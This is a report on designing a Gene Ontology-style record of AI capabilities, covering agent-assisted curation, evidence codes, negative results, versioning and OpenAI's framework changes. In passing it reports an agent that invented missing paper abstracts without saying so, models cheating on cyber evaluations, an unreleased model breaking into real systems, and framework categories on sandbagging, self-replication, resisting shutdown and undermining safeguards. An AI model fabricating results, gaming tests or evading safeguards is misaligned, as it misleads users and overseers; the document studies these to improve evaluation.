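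Those models are now several generations old, and GO has moved on to an agent, which plans a task and uses tools to carry it out. It runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The agent researches a requested term, drafts the entry and runs the same kind of validation software that human editors use. Aleksander and colleagues were still evaluating it in late 2025. By January 2026, Wood and colleagues reported that GO's editors were using it in production for a growing number of routine tasks.

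Mondo's *Dragon-AI-Agent PR Analysis* (2025) found that editors of the disease ontology had accepted 11 of the 25 changes by the agent that they had decided on. At the anatomy ontology Uberon (2025), editors accepted all 14 changes but had to correct eight first. The samples are small, and the requests may have differed in difficulty.

Agents can also read papers and propose annotations. GOFlowLLM, a system that follows GO's own flowcharts for one type of RNA, screened 6,996 papers in under 57 hours and proposed 1,826 annotations. Curators checked a sample and agreed with the chosen term 87% of the time. The task is narrow and has unusually clear instructions, and a 13% error rate is high for databases meant to have almost no errors. *Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes* (2026) reports a more recent test, on descriptions of animals'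 physical features, in which agents differed from human curators no more than the curators differed from one another.

Agents can also fail without reporting it. *Agents for Everyone* (Carbon, Moxon and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2026 workshop where 37 participants practised with an agent. In one exercise, the agent had to add the abstracts of listed papers to a table. For some participants the connection to PubMed failed, so the agent used another source that cut the text short, then made up the missing parts. Many participants noticed that the abstracts were plausible but not real. The organisers normally run a program that compares the agent's output with the original source, but they left it out to keep the workshop simple. An ontology of AI capabilities should have such a program from the start, to confirm that every success rate in an annotation appears in the cited report.

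GO is much stricter about using AI to predict what a gene does when nobody has done the experiment. The latest CAFA competition, which tests programs that make such predictions, drew a record number of teams, many of which used deep learning. GO leaves these predictions out because they aren't precise enough. It accepts some computed annotations, mainly from rules that experts have reviewed, and marks them as computed. Mistakes in the underlying evidence would spread widely, since Wood and colleagues estimate that 1.2 million manual annotations support more than a billion inferred ones.

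The same distinction would make sense for AI models. An agent that copies a success rate from a test report is doing a curator's job, and a person can check the rate against the report. A program that estimates a model's chance of success from its ability profile, as ADeLe's does, is making a prediction, so by GO's standard its estimates don't belong in the record.

### Could curators keep up with new models?

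A gene's function doesn't change while curators work, so if an experiment from 1995 correctly showed what a yeast protein does, a curator can record it today and the annotation will be just as useful. GO's curators still fill gaps from old papers. Curators of AI capability terms would have less time, because new models can appear within months. OpenAI was restricting internal work on the unreleased Astra in August 2026, and by mid-November it had published a system card for GPT-6.2. A term request that took several weeks would have used up a good part of that time.

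The comparison holds better for terms than for annotations. A definition of "finding an unknown flaw in a database server" will work for the next model as well as this one. An annotation becomes less relevant once people stop using the model it describes, though it remains true, since Heron, the imaginary model in the software-testing example, will always have written 41 valid tests for 50 bugs in that setup. Records of failure also become outdated sooner than records of success, because a tester with better tools might get the old model to succeed.

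This estimate of the work assumes that the ontology has 200 terms and that developers release 20 models a year that are worth tracking. If testers report two results for each model and term, one with safeguards on and one with safeguards off, curators would write 8,000 annotations a year (20 × 200 × 2), compared with GO's net gain of about 46,000. The estimate also assumes that each annotation takes two hours, including a check by a second curator, and that a full-time curator works 1,600 hours a year.

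| Plan | Annotations a year | Hours of work | Full-time curators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 terms, by hand | 8,000 | 16,000 | 10 |
| All 200 terms, with an agent writing the drafts | 8,000 | About 4,800 | 3 |
| Only the 30 terms closest to policy thresholds, by hand | 1,200 | 2,400 | 1.5 |

The second plan assumes that a curator needs 20 minutes to check each draft and has to redo 13% of drafts from scratch, which is GOFlowLLM's rate of disagreement. The hours are guesses, and the workload would double if each annotation took four hours instead of two. Editors would also need time for the terms themselves, which would add one full-time job if each term took one eight-hour day per year.

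Ten curators is a lot for a field that has 100 to 200 worldwide, but it isn't impossible. Each model would take 800 hours of curation, so ten curators working together would finish about two weeks after the test results came in. Getting the test results would be harder, and most of the grid would probably stay empty. GO's curators read about experiments that biologists were doing anyway, whereas someone would have to run all 8,000 of these tests, and those that measure uplift need human volunteers.

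It would therefore be sensible to start with the 30 or so terms that matter most for thresholds, rather than aim for complete coverage. Curators could also skip minor updates to a model unless somebody reports a change in what it can do. They could fill some of the remaining gaps by inference, as GO does. Experiments on human genes alone provided annotations for 68% of them, and inference from related genes in other species raised this to 82%. Curators could similarly assume that a new model can do whatever its predecessor could. But developers can remove an ability in training, deliberately or not, so the annotation would need to be labelled as inferred until someone runs the test.

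An agent could find reports, copy out the figures and setups, and draft new terms. *Large Language Models in Bio-Ontology Research* reports that the Artificial Intelligence Ontology, which defines AI concepts and methods, already combines manual curation with help from language models to keep pace with the field. People should still decide whether a test fits a term's definition, because a plausible mistake would be hardest to spot there. Testers shouldn't have to wait weeks for a new term, so they could use a provisional identifier at once, and editors could confirm or replace it later.

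Before relying on an agent, the ontology's maintainers would need to measure how much it misses. *FlyAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tests this for fruit fly genes. An agent gets a gene's name, a short description and access to 16,898 papers, and has to recover as many of the experts' annotations as it can. Curators of AI capabilities could write a few hundred annotations by hand and test an agent against them. They would have to repeat the test whenever they changed the underlying model, and Wood and colleagues consider this kind of evaluation the main cost of developing a curation agent.

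Using AI agents to curate terms about AI capabilities also creates a conflict of interest that biology doesn't have. An agent like GO's, which runs on Claude, would record evidence about Claude and its competitors. As a precaution, agents from two developers could draft each annotation independently and send every disagreement to a curator. This would catch a bias towards one company's models, but not an error that both agents make.

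## How should the evidence for a capability claim be recorded?

A curator who copies a success rate from a test report should also record the kind of test, the conditions, and who ran it. The evidence codes of the Gene Ontology (GO) are a good model, but AI needs its own codes because a benchmark score and a real-world incident support different claims. Failures are harder to record than successes, since published results often leave out the details needed to tell whether the model can't do something or the tester didn't try hard enough.

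### GO's evidence codes

GO's codes fall into seven families:

| Family | What the claim rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | A test of this gene product | IDA, inferred from direct assay |
| High-throughput | Automated experiments on many samples at once | HDA, inferred from high-throughput direct assay |
| Phylogenetic | Experiments on related genes, which curators trace through the genes' family tree | IBA, inferred from biological aspect of ancestor |
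| Computational | A computed comparison, such as a similar sequence, that a curator has usually reviewed | ISS, inferred from sequence similarity |
| Author statement | A sentence in a paper, rather than the paper's own data | TAS, traceable author statement |
| Curator inference | A curator's reasoning from other annotations | IC, inferred by curator |
| Automatic | Software alone | IEA, inferred from electronic annotation |

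The 2013 guide by Balakrishnan and colleagues has no separate high-throughput or phylogenetic family of evidence codes, so the list has grown since then. A code identifies the kind of evidence but not its quality, so a careless enzyme test gets the same code as a careful one.

One paper can justify several codes. Suppose a protein's sequence suggests that it attaches phosphate groups to three amino acids, but the experiments show this for only two. Balakrishnan and colleagues tell curators to use an experimental code for those two. Curators can add a second annotation for all three, with the code for sequence similarity. Similarly, suppose a laboratory showed that Heron, the imaginary model from the software-testing example, writes reproduction tests, and remarked that it can probably write load tests too. The two claims would need different codes.

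The Gene Ontology (GO) strongly discourages curators from using the evidence code "Traceable Author Statement" (TAS), because they can usually find the original experiment and cite that instead. Curators of AI capabilities should likewise find the original source behind a news story and cite that.

### The Evidence and Conclusion Ontology

GO's codes are broad. IDA, for example, covers enzyme tests, binding tests and microscope images of where a protein sits in the cell. Databases that need more detail use the Evidence and Conclusion Ontology (ECO), which began as a collection of the codes that GO and its member databases were using. ECO grew from about 127 terms in its first version in early 2005 (Chibucos, Mungall and colleagues, 2014, *Standardized description of scientific evidence using the Evidence Ontology (ECO)*) to 1,515 by 2018 (Giglio, Tauber and colleagues, 2018, *ECO, the Evidence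 & Conclusion Ontology*).

Early versions of ECO mixed terms for the experiment, terms for the resulting data, and terms for whether a person or a computer had made the annotation. ECO's editors therefore divided the ontology into two branches. The "evidence" branch contains kinds of information that support a claim. The "assertion method" branch covers how the claim was made, and its two main terms are manual and automatic.

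Editors can combine the branches. BLAST, for instance, searches a database for similar sequences. If a person reviews the matches before annotating a protein, the code is "BLAST evidence used in manual assertion". If software copies the annotation without review, the evidence is the same but the assertion is automatic. Users can then search for all claims based on BLAST, or only those a person checked.

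Detail about evidence is easier to remove later than to add. For example, the Evidence and Conclusion Ontology (ECO) has a term for a motility assay, which tests whether cells move. Software can convert that term to the Gene Ontology's broader code IDA (inferred from direct assay), but someone would have to reread the paper to recover the specific term from IDA.

An AI version should keep the same two branches. Besides "manual" and "automatic", it would need a third assertion method, "drafted by an AI agent and checked by a person", since agents will probably write most of the drafts.

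### Failed, barely tested or never tested?

GO's curators can add NOT to an annotation. A sample record from Balakrishnan and colleagues marks the mouse protein Cadps as NOT involved in exocytosis, a process by which cells release substances. The evidence comes from a mutant form of the gene, and the record lists the cell types in the experiment. A record of a negative result for an AI model should likewise include the setup in which the model was tested.

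GO also has a code for missing evidence, ND ("no data"). A curator who has searched the literature and found nothing about what a gene product does attaches ND to the broadest term, "molecular function". This distinguishes a search that found nothing from a record left blank. Curators remove the ND annotation once they can make one based on evidence.

A record of AI capabilities would need four states for a capability that nobody has demonstrated:

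| State | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tested and failed | The tester tried hard, and there were enough attempts to make a success rate above a stated minimum unlikely | Heron wrote no valid load tests in 300 attempts with suitable tools |
| Tested too weakly to tell | A capable model could easily have failed too | Heron wrote no valid load tests in 5 attempts |
| Never tested | A curator searched and found no test | Nobody has published a test of Heron on load tests |
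| Blank | Nobody has searched | There is no record |

The number of attempts sets a limit on what a failure can show. A model with success rate p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with n failures at 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails every attempt at a task, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 1% after 300 attempts and 45% after five. AISI ran some older models, including Claude Opus 4.5, only five times at the full budget of 100 million tokens on its 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, and every run failed. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester who stopped after two attempts would have had a 49% chance (0.7²) of seeing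 only failures.

Partial progress can provide more evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 came second in the same test and completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, which suggests that it wasn't close to finishing.

Whether a result counts as "failed" or "too weak" also depends on the lowest success rate that matters to the reader. Fifty failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 5.8%. That is enough for a software company to conclude that the model is no use to it, but someone applying a policy that requires action at 3% would need 99 failures in a row. The record should therefore give the number of attempts, so that software can work out the state for each reader's minimum.

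More attempts don't help if every one has the same flaw, such as a token limit that is too low or broken software. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran some published tests of Pythia, a family of open language models. On one reasoning test, the official records contained empty answers, which had scored zero. When the team ran the models locally, the models gave answers and scored low, but above zero. A curator who had copied the official zeros would have recorded a technical fault as an inability.

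A failure is most informative when the test is easier than the real activity. In an invented example from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a model answers multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems. If it scores below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, it almost certainly can't give expert help in a real laboratory. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that it can.

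### Disagreement and copied errors

Biologists' experience suggests that curators will often disagree even when they follow the same rules. Camon and colleagues (2005) found that GO curators annotating the same papers chose exactly the same term only about 40% of the time, though some of the other choices were broader or narrower versions of the same term. Another researcher, whose work Balakrishnan and colleagues describe, interviewed GO's curators and found that neither education nor experience explained how much their annotations varied. GO now holds regular exercises in which curators annotate the same paper, compare their choices and agree on the best ones. Curators of AI capabilities should hold these exercises from the start and publish how often they agree.

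Copying is a bigger danger, because it can repeat one mistake thousands of times. Curators and software often give a newly sequenced protein the function of a similar protein that is already in a database. If the first entry is wrong, every later entry copied from it is wrong too. In *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, Schnoes and colleagues (2009) checked 37 families of enzymes in four databases. Swiss-Prot, which experts curate by hand, had almost no errors for most families. In the other three, average error rates ranged from 5% to 63% across the six larger groups the families belong to. In most of the errors, the entry gave a more specific function than the evidence supported.

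GO's rules for manual copying limit the damage in three ways:

- The curator must identify the gene that the annotation came from.
- That gene must have experimental evidence of its own, so nobody can copy from a copy.
- Curators may not copy a NOT annotation.

Giglio and colleagues point out that recording the source also makes errors easier to repair. If a paper turns out to be wrong, software can find every annotation that depends on it.

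All three rules would suit AI. Suppose a curator infers that Heron 2 can write reproduction tests because Heron can. Curators could not then use Heron 2's record as evidence for Heron 3 until somebody had tested Heron 2. They also would not infer from Heron's failures that Heron 2 fails, because a newer model may well succeed where the old one failed.

Conflicting results aren't always errors, though. Published scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, include both 63.7 and 48.8. Batzner and colleagues explain that the testers used different software to run the test. Their database keeps both scores, with the details that distinguish them. Deleting one as a mistake would have hidden how much the software affects the score.

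### Evidence codes for AI

The eight codes below would cover most of the evidence that risk evaluators now use. The letters are only suggestions.

| Code | Evidence | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | Automated benchmark | A success rate on many short tasks | Success on a long project |
| AT | Long agentic task | Completing a whole activity in one environment | Success where conditions differ, such as against active defenders |
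| RT | Expert red-teaming | That a skilled person got the model to succeed, and how | A reliable success rate, or inability |
| UT | Controlled uplift trial | How much the model helped these participants over this baseline | Help for other users or over other baselines |
| OI | Observed incident | That a system did this at least once outside a test | A success rate, or the inability of models with no incidents |
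| DS | Developer's statement | That the developer made the claim | The claim itself, without further evidence |
| RM | Inference from a related model | A provisional assumption until somebody runs the test | Inability, or a further inference |
| FC | Forecast | Plans for what to test and when | Any claim about what a model can do now |

Benchmarks and long agentic tasks need separate codes because a model can do much better on short tasks than on a full attack, as Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra showed. Long tasks also leave things out. The AI Security Institute (AISI) noted earlier in 2026 that its simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts. A model can also reach the goal by cheating. *Updates on AISI's work* reported in July 2026 that the institute had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.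 A curator should therefore check whether anyone has read the transcripts.

Red-teaming, in which experts probe a model by hand, is useful for finding abilities that no benchmark covers. The experts change their approach as they learn, so their success rate isn't meaningful. Their failures are also weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, because a different expert might have succeeded.

An incident is strong evidence that a system can do something under real conditions. For example, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's actual systems, not a simulation of them. But whether an incident happens also depends on the model's propensities and opportunities, so a model that has never attacked anyone may be incapable, unwilling or well contained.

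Curators should use the code for developers' statements only when a claim has no published test. If a developer publishes the test and its setup, the curator should use the test's code and name the developer as the evaluator. The exact wording of a statement matters. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached its Critical threshold, which left open whether the model had the capability. Recording this as "has Critical cyber capability" would be an overprediction of the kind that Schnoes and colleagues found.

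Forecasts need a code mainly so that software can exclude them. They also go out of date quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's November 2025 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, AISI shortened this to 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth in task length over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Newer models then beat the earlier projections.

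Evidence recorded under different codes will sometimes support different conclusions about the same capability. The codes let readers see what evidence there is, but how to weigh it is a separate problem.

### What each record must hold

Researchers have already proposed several lists of what testers should report. STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. Every Eval Ever provides a common file format and a shared database for results of all kinds. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* describes the parts of an evaluation without prescribing what to report, and *Audit Cards* (2025) concentrates on the context in which an audit takes place. Between them, they justify eight fields:

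- *Model version.* Balakrishnan and colleagues mention a paper on nerve growth whose authors worked with mouse and rat cells but didn't give the species of two of their genes. When somebody asked them, the genes turned out to be human. "GPT-6" would be just as ambiguous. STREAM requires a report to specify whether the tested version is the one the developer released and, for full marks, to estimate any difference in capability.
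- *Tools.* These include the software that lets a model act as an agent. Batzner and colleagues compared two such programs on a test of reproducing scientific results. Switching from one to the other substantially improved the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and reduced that of another.
- *Safeguards.* The record should specify whether they were on or off, and ideally there should be a result for each. Curators shouldn't assume that the result without safeguards is the higher one. McCaslin and colleagues note that models with safeguards sometimes score better, perhaps because the extra training that stops a model from refusing also makes it less capable.
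- *Elicitation effort.* This covers the prompts, any extra training, the number of tries per task and the budget of tokens or money. The *Conceptual Framework* separates these conditions from the identity of the model, so that a larger budget doesn't look like a new model.
- *Human baseline.* A score means little until the reader knows how people do on the same test. The record should describe who they were, how the tester recruited them and whether they took the same version.
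- *Sample size.* Curators need the number of different tasks and the number of attempts at each. A hundred attempts at one task and one attempt at each of a hundred tasks support different claims.
- *Uncertainty.* ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model's score of 87 may not show that it is better.
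- *Evaluator's independence.* Every Eval Ever has labels for tests by the model's developer, by an independent party and by the people who submitted the record. ISED also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. For dangerous capabilities, it would help to know who paid for the test and whether the developer could change the text.

The record also needs the name and exact version of the test. OpenAI reported that its models o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a version of a virology troubleshooting test where each question had one correct answer. The test's designers later recommended a harder version, in which a model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the first pair of scores would conclude that o3 was no better than o1.

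### How complete are published results?

The virology example comes from Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which measured how well three developers' reports from spring 2025 met STREAM. For each criterion, a report could satisfy it, partly satisfy it or fail it. This is how the reports did on their most fully described test:

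| Report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

The denominators differ because some criteria don't apply to every test. The companies could improve a lot by copying one another, since 16 of the 23 criteria were each partly met by at least one report. None of the three reports included an example question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

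The comparison has limits. The reports came out before STREAM, and all three analysts had helped write the standard, although they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. STREAM scores only the reporting, so a thorough description of a badly designed test can get full marks. It also excludes uplift trials and red-teaming. No comparable score seems to exist for the system cards of 2026. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

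Broader collections have similar gaps. By May 2026, Every Eval Ever had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models, but 98% of the results don't identify the service or computer system that ran the model. On average across 31 reporting formats, only 23% of results include the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Evaluation Cards, a website that analyses reported results, finds that 78% of them leave out at least one detail of the setup (*A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*). Most of these results come from ordinary benchmarks, so records of tests for dangerous capabilities may be more or less complete.

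If an ontology accepted only complete records, it would have to reject most of what testers publish. Batzner and colleagues accept partial records and mark what is missing, which is the better choice here too. Four fields should be compulsory, though: the model, the state of its safeguards, the number of attempts and the evaluator. Without them, a reader can't tell what a success or failure means. (Where a detail is too hazardous to publish, STREAM allows an independent party to confirm it instead.)

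Every Eval Ever could also save an ontology's builders a lot of work. It already converts results from three widely used testing programs, checks each submission for errors, and stores corrections separately rather than overwriting accepted records. Its format works best for text-based tests of single models and only partly supports teams of agents. For use in an ontology, it would need a link from each result to a defined capability, and extra fields for uplift trials and incidents.

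### A sample record

The example record below covers AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra on the simulated network Zero Energy. Most of the entries come from the introduction to AISI's announcement. Some details come from two news reports, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). "Blank" marks what the introduction leaves out. The capability term is invented.

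| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Compromising a company network from start to finish | Curator |
| State | Tested and succeeded | Curator |
| Evidence code | AT, long agentic task | Curator |
| Assertion method | Manual | Curator |
| Test | Zero Energy, with stronger security than AISI's earlier network and no planted way in; test version blank | AISI |
| Model version | GPT-6.2 Astra; exact build blank | AISI |
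| Tools | Blank | |
| Safeguards | Cyber safeguards off | AISI |
| Elicitation effort | Prompts and token budget blank; the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing | Thesis9 |
| Human help | None | AISI |
| Defenders | None watching | Thesis9 |
| Known faults | A setup error gave the model a head start | Thesis9 |
| Human baseline | Blank | |
| Sample size | 12 attempts at one network, all successful | EconoTimes |
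| Uncertainty | Blank; by the curator's calculation, a success rate of at least 78% on this network, at 95% confidence | Curator |
| Check for cheating | Blank | |
| Evaluator's independence | A UK government body; any right of OpenAI to review the text blank | AISI |

Before publishing the record, a curator should look for the missing details in AISI's full technical paper and leave any that aren't there marked as missing. The setup error needs the most attention. If the head start let the model skip a step that the term's definition includes, the curator should choose a narrower term.

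The 78% figure comes from the same reasoning as the limit for failures (0.05^(1/12) = 0.78). It applies only to Zero Energy, which is a sample of one for judging whether the model can break into company networks in general.

GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model, would need its own record. EconoTimes reports that it completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The curator should enter 11 successes in 11 completed attempts and note the interrupted run, because "11 of 12" would count a technical fault as a failure by the model.

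GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but AISI's introduction doesn't give the number of attempts. A curator therefore can't yet choose between "tested and failed" and "tested too weakly to tell". If Sol also had 12 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 22%, so the result would count as "tested too weakly to tell" for a policy that requires action at 3%.

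## How can terms change without making old results unreadable?

A capability record stays useful only while readers can find out what its terms meant when the curator wrote it. In biological ontologies, editors may retire a term, but they never delete it or reuse its identifier. An ontology of AI capabilities could adopt the same rule. It would also have to track versions of the test, the model and the threshold, which all change independently.

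### How the Gene Ontology retires a term

Editors first have to decide whether a change needs a new term. According to OBO Foundry's *Stability of Term Meaning (principle 19)*, they may correct or clarify a definition as long as it still covers the same things. If the new wording would cover different things, they must create a new term with a new identifier. Discovering 2,000 more proteins that fit a definition does not require a new term, because the definition already covered them.

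One of the terms that the Gene Ontology (GO) has retired is *methylated histone binding* (GO:0035064). Histones are proteins that DNA winds around, and the term covered any protein that attaches to a histone with a particular chemical mark. GO's editors decided that this left out the important part, which is whether the protein reads such marks or adds and removes them. Combining the OBO Foundry's rules with Gene Ontology's *Obsoleting an Existing Ontology Term*, a retirement goes roughly like this:

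1. An editor looks up who has used the term and emails those groups with the reason, the number of experimental annotations and a deadline. If nobody objects in time, the editor goes ahead.
2. The editor puts "obsolete" in front of the name and sets a flag that software can read. The identifier and the written definition stay.
3. The editor removes the term's relations and repairs any chain that ran through it. If A was part of B and B was part of C, then after B's retirement A is part of C.
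4. The editor records the reason. (The OBO Foundry makes this optional, but a capability ontology shouldn't.)
5. The editor links to a successor, if there is one. Cell Ontology's *Keep terms up-to-date* explains the two kinds of link: with "replaced by", software can safely move old annotations to the new term, whereas with "consider", a person has to decide.
6. The change appears in the next dated release. Under OBO Foundry's *Versioning (principle 4)*, nobody may alter an earlier release, even to fix a mistake, and it must stay available permanently.

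GONUTS's *GO:0035064 ! obsolete methylated histone binding* reproduces the retired histone entry, which has only a "consider" link, to *histone reader activity*. This helps explain why GO couldn't rely on software to update the 2,000 or more affected annotations. At 20 minutes each, manual review would have taken one curator about 670 hours, or five months.

GO retired 4,173 terms between November 2022 and July 2025, almost one in ten of the 43,311 it started with. At that rate, an ontology of 200 capability terms would lose about seven a year. If each retired term had 80 annotations (two years' worth, if 20 models a year are tested with and without safeguards, as estimated earlier), the reviews would take about 190 hours a year. A young ontology would probably change faster.

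A term's wording can change while its identifier stays the same. *Understanding how and why the Gene Ontology and its annotations evolve* (Huntley, Sawford and colleagues, 2014) reports that the Gene Ontology's editors had changed the entry for *apoptotic process*, a form of cell death, 54 times under the same identifier by 2014. Most of the edits were minor, such as new synonyms, but some refined the definition. Relations between terms can also change. In November 2011, the editors removed a link between a function and a process because they found that proteins with that function didn't always take part directly in the process. This removed about 2,500 annotations that software had inferred through the link.

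Gene Ontology's *GO citation policy and license* therefore asks researchers to state the release date and preferably also the DOI, a permanent identifier for the archived files. Giving both helps readers catch errors. For example, Aleksander and colleagues misprint the year of the older release in their comparison as 2025, but the link beside it gives the correct 2022 date.

### Do changes to GO alter published conclusions?

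Biologists often use GO for enrichment analysis. An experiment gives them a list of genes, such as those that are unusually active in patients, and software looks for GO terms that appear in the list more often than expected by chance. Researchers use those terms to interpret the experiment, so a change in GO can change the interpretation of the same data.

Jacobson, Sedeño-Cortés and Pavlidis (2018), in *Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology and their impact on genomic data*, analysed 2,573 published gene lists twice, once with the Gene Ontology (GO) from around the time of publication and once with GO as of January 2018. They compared the two sets of significant terms using the Jaccard index, the number of terms in both sets divided by the number in either. They also compared the old results for one list with the new results for an unrelated list, to see how much similarity arises by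 chance.

For 53% of the lists, the old and new results were more alike than 95% of the unrelated pairs. The share was 71% for lists up to 10 years old, 55% for those between 10 and 12 years old, and 38% for those between 12 and 16. This is a lenient test, because an index as low as 0.01 could pass it. But the index can be low even when the original finding remains. The average number of significant terms rose from 21 to 110, so even if all 21 original terms were still among the 110, the index would be only 0.19 (21 ÷ 110).

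Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, tried to separate the effect of new terms from that of new annotations. They took gene lists from 104 disease analyses, based on more than 23,000 human samples, and reanalyzed them with versions of GO from 2004 to 2015. With the 2004 ontology and 2015 annotations, the median Jaccard index against the latest results was 0.27. With the 2015 ontology and annotations from 2010 or earlier, it was at most 0.1. New evidence seems to have changed the conclusions more than new terms did.

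Their influenza example shows how this happens. Scientists had known since 1981 that the body produces a substance called interferon-gamma in response to the virus. GO had no term for the response to interferon-gamma until March 2008, and by 2011 curators had linked only 15 human genes to the term. It became significant for the influenza list only in 2012, when that number reached 87. A researcher who ran the analysis in 2010 could have concluded that the data showed no immune response.

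GO looked more stable in an earlier study by Groß and colleagues. According to *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations*, the study found that results changed surprisingly little if a closely related term counted as a match. Tomczak and colleagues point out that the study used only two datasets and compared versions at most four years apart. Both findings are probably right, since small yearly changes add up over a decade and counting only identical terms exaggerates them.

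In the first years of a capability ontology, a regulator may search for a capability and find nothing because curators haven't yet defined the term or processed the relevant reports. Any published conclusion based on such a search should cite the ontology release used, so that others can repeat the search later.

### Four version numbers

A record of an AI model's capabilities depends on four things that change separately:

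| What changes | How fast | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The term | Almost one in ten retired in under three years, at GO's rate | Identifier and ontology release |
| The test | Whenever its designers correct it or make it harder | Test version, and the result for each task |
| The model | Every few months | Exact build, with its tools and safeguards |
| The threshold | OpenAI's first set lasted 16 months; Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice in 2026 | Policy version, in a separate assessment |

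The first three belong in the annotation. The threshold should go in a separate assessment that cites the annotation, because a company can rewrite its policy without anyone learning anything new about the model. Suppose a company's policy requires action at 80%. Heron, with 41 valid tests for 50 bugs (82%), gets the assessment "crossed". If the company later raises the figure to 85%, it adds a second assessment, "not crossed", under the new policy version. The annotation stays the same, so readers can see that only the policy changed.

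### What OpenAI changed in 2025

The first version of the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), adopted that December, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. Each had four levels (low, medium, high and critical), for a total of sixteen definitions. Version 2, from April 2025, changed or removed all sixteen and has three tracked categories with two levels each, High and Critical.

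Even the word "high" changed meaning. In 2023 it was a level of risk, which OpenAI scored before and after its safety measures. In version 2 it is a level of capability, and OpenAI assesses safeguards separately. A score of "medium after mitigations" has no equivalent in version 2 because it combines what the model could do with how well its safeguards worked. OpenAI says it removed the two lower levels because they had no operational role, although under the first version it could release only models that scored medium or below after mitigations.

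The same finding can get a different grade under each version, and the grades move in both directions:

| Finding | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The model enables anyone, even without training, to make a known biological weapon | Critical | High |
| It enables an expert to develop a new but weak biological threat | High | Below High |
| It finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, but not in all software | High | Critical |
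| It can survive and copy itself in the wild with minimal instructions | Critical | No level; OpenAI only researches it |

OpenAI published a log of twelve key changes with version 2, which is more than many ontologies provide. But the log omits a change to the Critical cyber threshold, which used to require exploits "across all software projects", so readers have to compare the two versions to notice it.

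If the 2023 categories had been terms in an ontology, its editors would have had to retire all four. Mondo's *merging and obsoleting* lists "out of scope" and "term split" as standard reasons for retiring a term, but not a change in meaning. The identifiers below are invented.

| Retired term | Reason | Consider | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAI:1, obsolete cybersecurity | Meaning changed | OAI:6 | The old term was a risk of attacks; the new one is an ability and includes defence |
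| OAI:2, obsolete CBRN | Term split | OAI:5, OAI:10 | Sort old results by type of weapon |
| OAI:3, obsolete persuasion | Out of scope | OAI:8, OAI:11 | Only for old tests of social engineering (OAI:8) or deception (OAI:11) |
| OAI:4, obsolete model autonomy | Term split | OAI:7, OAI:8, OAI:9 | Sort old results by task |

The new terms would need these entries:

| New term | Definition, shortened | Status in version 2 |
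|---|---|---|
| OAI:5, biological and chemical | Speeding up research in these fields and widening access to it | Tracked |
| OAI:6, cybersecurity | Helping to develop tools and carry out operations for attack or defence | Tracked |
| OAI:7, AI self-improvement | Accelerating AI research | Tracked |
| OAI:8, long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction | Research |
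| OAI:9, autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources | Research |
| OAI:10, nuclear and radiological | Helping to create such a threat | Research |
| OAI:11, undermining safeguards | Acting against the safeguards placed on the model | Research |

Version 2 also includes sandbagging, a category with no clear predecessor, in which a model performs differently in a test than it would in real use. OpenAI defines both sandbagging and undermining safeguards as an "ability and propensity", so an ontology that separates abilities from propensities would have to divide each category.

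None of the four retired entries has a "replaced by" link, so software couldn't carry over any old scores. That is inconvenient but correct, given how the grades moved. Narrower terms would have avoided most of this problem. A record that a model found an unknown flaw in a hardened system would have kept the same term, and editors would have changed only the mapping from that term to OpenAI's thresholds.

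The next revision will raise the same problem. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Astra seems to have reached Critical before that update, so an assessment of Astra should keep citing version 2 after a new version appears.

### Which old claims need a new test?

It would be wasteful to repeat every test after every change. Whether an old claim still holds depends on the kind of change and on whether the claim was a success or a failure:

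| Change | Old successes | Old failures |
|---|---|---|
| The definition narrows | Recheck | Carry over |
| The definition widens | Carry over | Recheck |
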